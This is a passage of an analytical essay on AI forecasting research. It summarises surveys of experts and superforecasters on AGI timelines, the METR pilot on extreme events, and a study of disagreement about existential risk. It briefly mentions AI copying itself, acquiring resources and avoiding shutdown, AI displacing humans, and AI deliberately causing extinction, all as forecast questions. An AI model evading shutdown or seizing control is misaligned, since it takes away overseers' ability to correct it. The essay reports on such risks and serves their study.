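The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a larger panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

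The panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that had automated AI research might still not meet that definition. A late AGI date could therefore reflect doubts about when the loop starts, how fast it runs, or how far its gains spread beyond AI research. The panel had nonetheless raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

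Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast slow change, but they expect the delay to come mainly from adoption rather than from AI research. Evidence that hospitals and factories were quickly reorganising around AI would change their forecast more than evidence of a faster software loop.

A model of slow progress doesn't always lead to a late forecast. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a route through robots and factories that takes until the 2040s, but it still gives even odds of a takeoff by 2032.

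### What sceptics expect if progress triples

In its pilot, METR also asked about four extreme events, as stand-ins for AI transforming or destabilising society. The events included a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

Both groups then assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. For example, if the assumption tripled both estimates, a forecaster at 20 percent would move to 60 percent and one at 0.4 percent would move to 1.2 percent, and the first would still consider the event 50 times as likely as the second does.

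The two groups' written reasons suggest that they pictured different scenarios. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that even AGI would cause such events, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The groups may still have been disagreeing about loops, but about those that run through factories and the wider economy.

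METR treats the results as suggestive because the study had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But a longer study two years earlier found much the same pattern.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

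The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

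Two of the questions bear directly on the software loop. One was whether the compute needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall 100-fold within a month. Participants tended to see such a drop as a sign that AI could improve itself. The other was whether AI would create and deploy new AI software autonomously.

As a simple test of how much the loop matters, the last column of the table combines each group's own view of how dangerous the event would be with the other group's probability that it will happen.

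| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't | Total risk | Total with the other group's chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold efficiency gain in a month | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 24.4% | 23.2% |
| 100-fold efficiency gain in a month | Sceptics | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 20.7% | 21.6% | 20.9% |
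| AI creates and deploys new AI | Sceptics | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |

Swapping beliefs about these events changes almost nothing. If the 100-fold gain did happen, the groups would be almost 32 percentage points apart, further than before. (The totals are approximate because the medians in one row can come from different people.)

This is good evidence that beliefs about a very fast loop before 2030 don't explain the gap, but weaker evidence about loop speed in general. A monthly 100-fold gain is an extreme test, and the concerned group's 23 percent probably includes fast loops that start in the 2030s or later. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions.

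### A gap of 405 years

Loop speed appears to matter more over the long run. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, at about 90 percent by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

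Sceptics explained the delay by arguing that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would advance more slowly than software, and that AI might run out of useful training data. Most of these are reasons to expect slow progress outside the laboratory. The sceptics' median estimate was about a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group. The question about displacement was ambiguous, though, because people might willingly hand decisions to AI systems that served them well, and some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad.

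The groups also came much closer when they considered other kinds of disaster and longer periods.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned estimate divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 |
| Any of several severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | About 5 |
| Any of these outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | About 1.3 |

The severe outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Changing the definition of disaster while keeping the same deadline removes most of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. Changing the deadline as well removes most of what is left. Only the part removed by changing the deadline looks like a disagreement about speed, since the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread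 it over the whole thousand years.

The two groups disagree most about how likely AI is to kill everyone without a human intending it. The concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at 12 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.02 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different views on whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

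Participants also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics' assumption is partly a belief about loop speed, so we can't neatly divide the disagreement into percentages for speed, alignment and human response.

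Participants disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean for risk. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Of the 22 participants, 10 thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, 8 of lower risk, and 4 of neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a warning of more dangerous systems to come.

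### Who has been right so far?

Forecasters have predicted AGI both too early and too late. The AI Futures Project recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. They could still be right, though that may depend on the definition of AGI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median date of 2050.

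Recent forecasts of measured progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of four minutes. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have reached about 43 minutes two years later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

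This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving on measurable tasks. It is a weaker reason to move every predicted date for superintelligence earlier, because those dates also depend on speed-ups that nobody has yet observed. The *AI 2027* team, for example, expected rapid progress and got it, but decided within a year that it had overestimated how much AI would help with research in the early stages.

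Accuracy about AI progress is also weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed strongly about extinction. If both groups make similar predictions for 2030, their accuracy cannot show which of them understands the danger better. Forecasters have no comparable track record on AI catastrophes, so estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent both rest on judgements that no one has been able to test.
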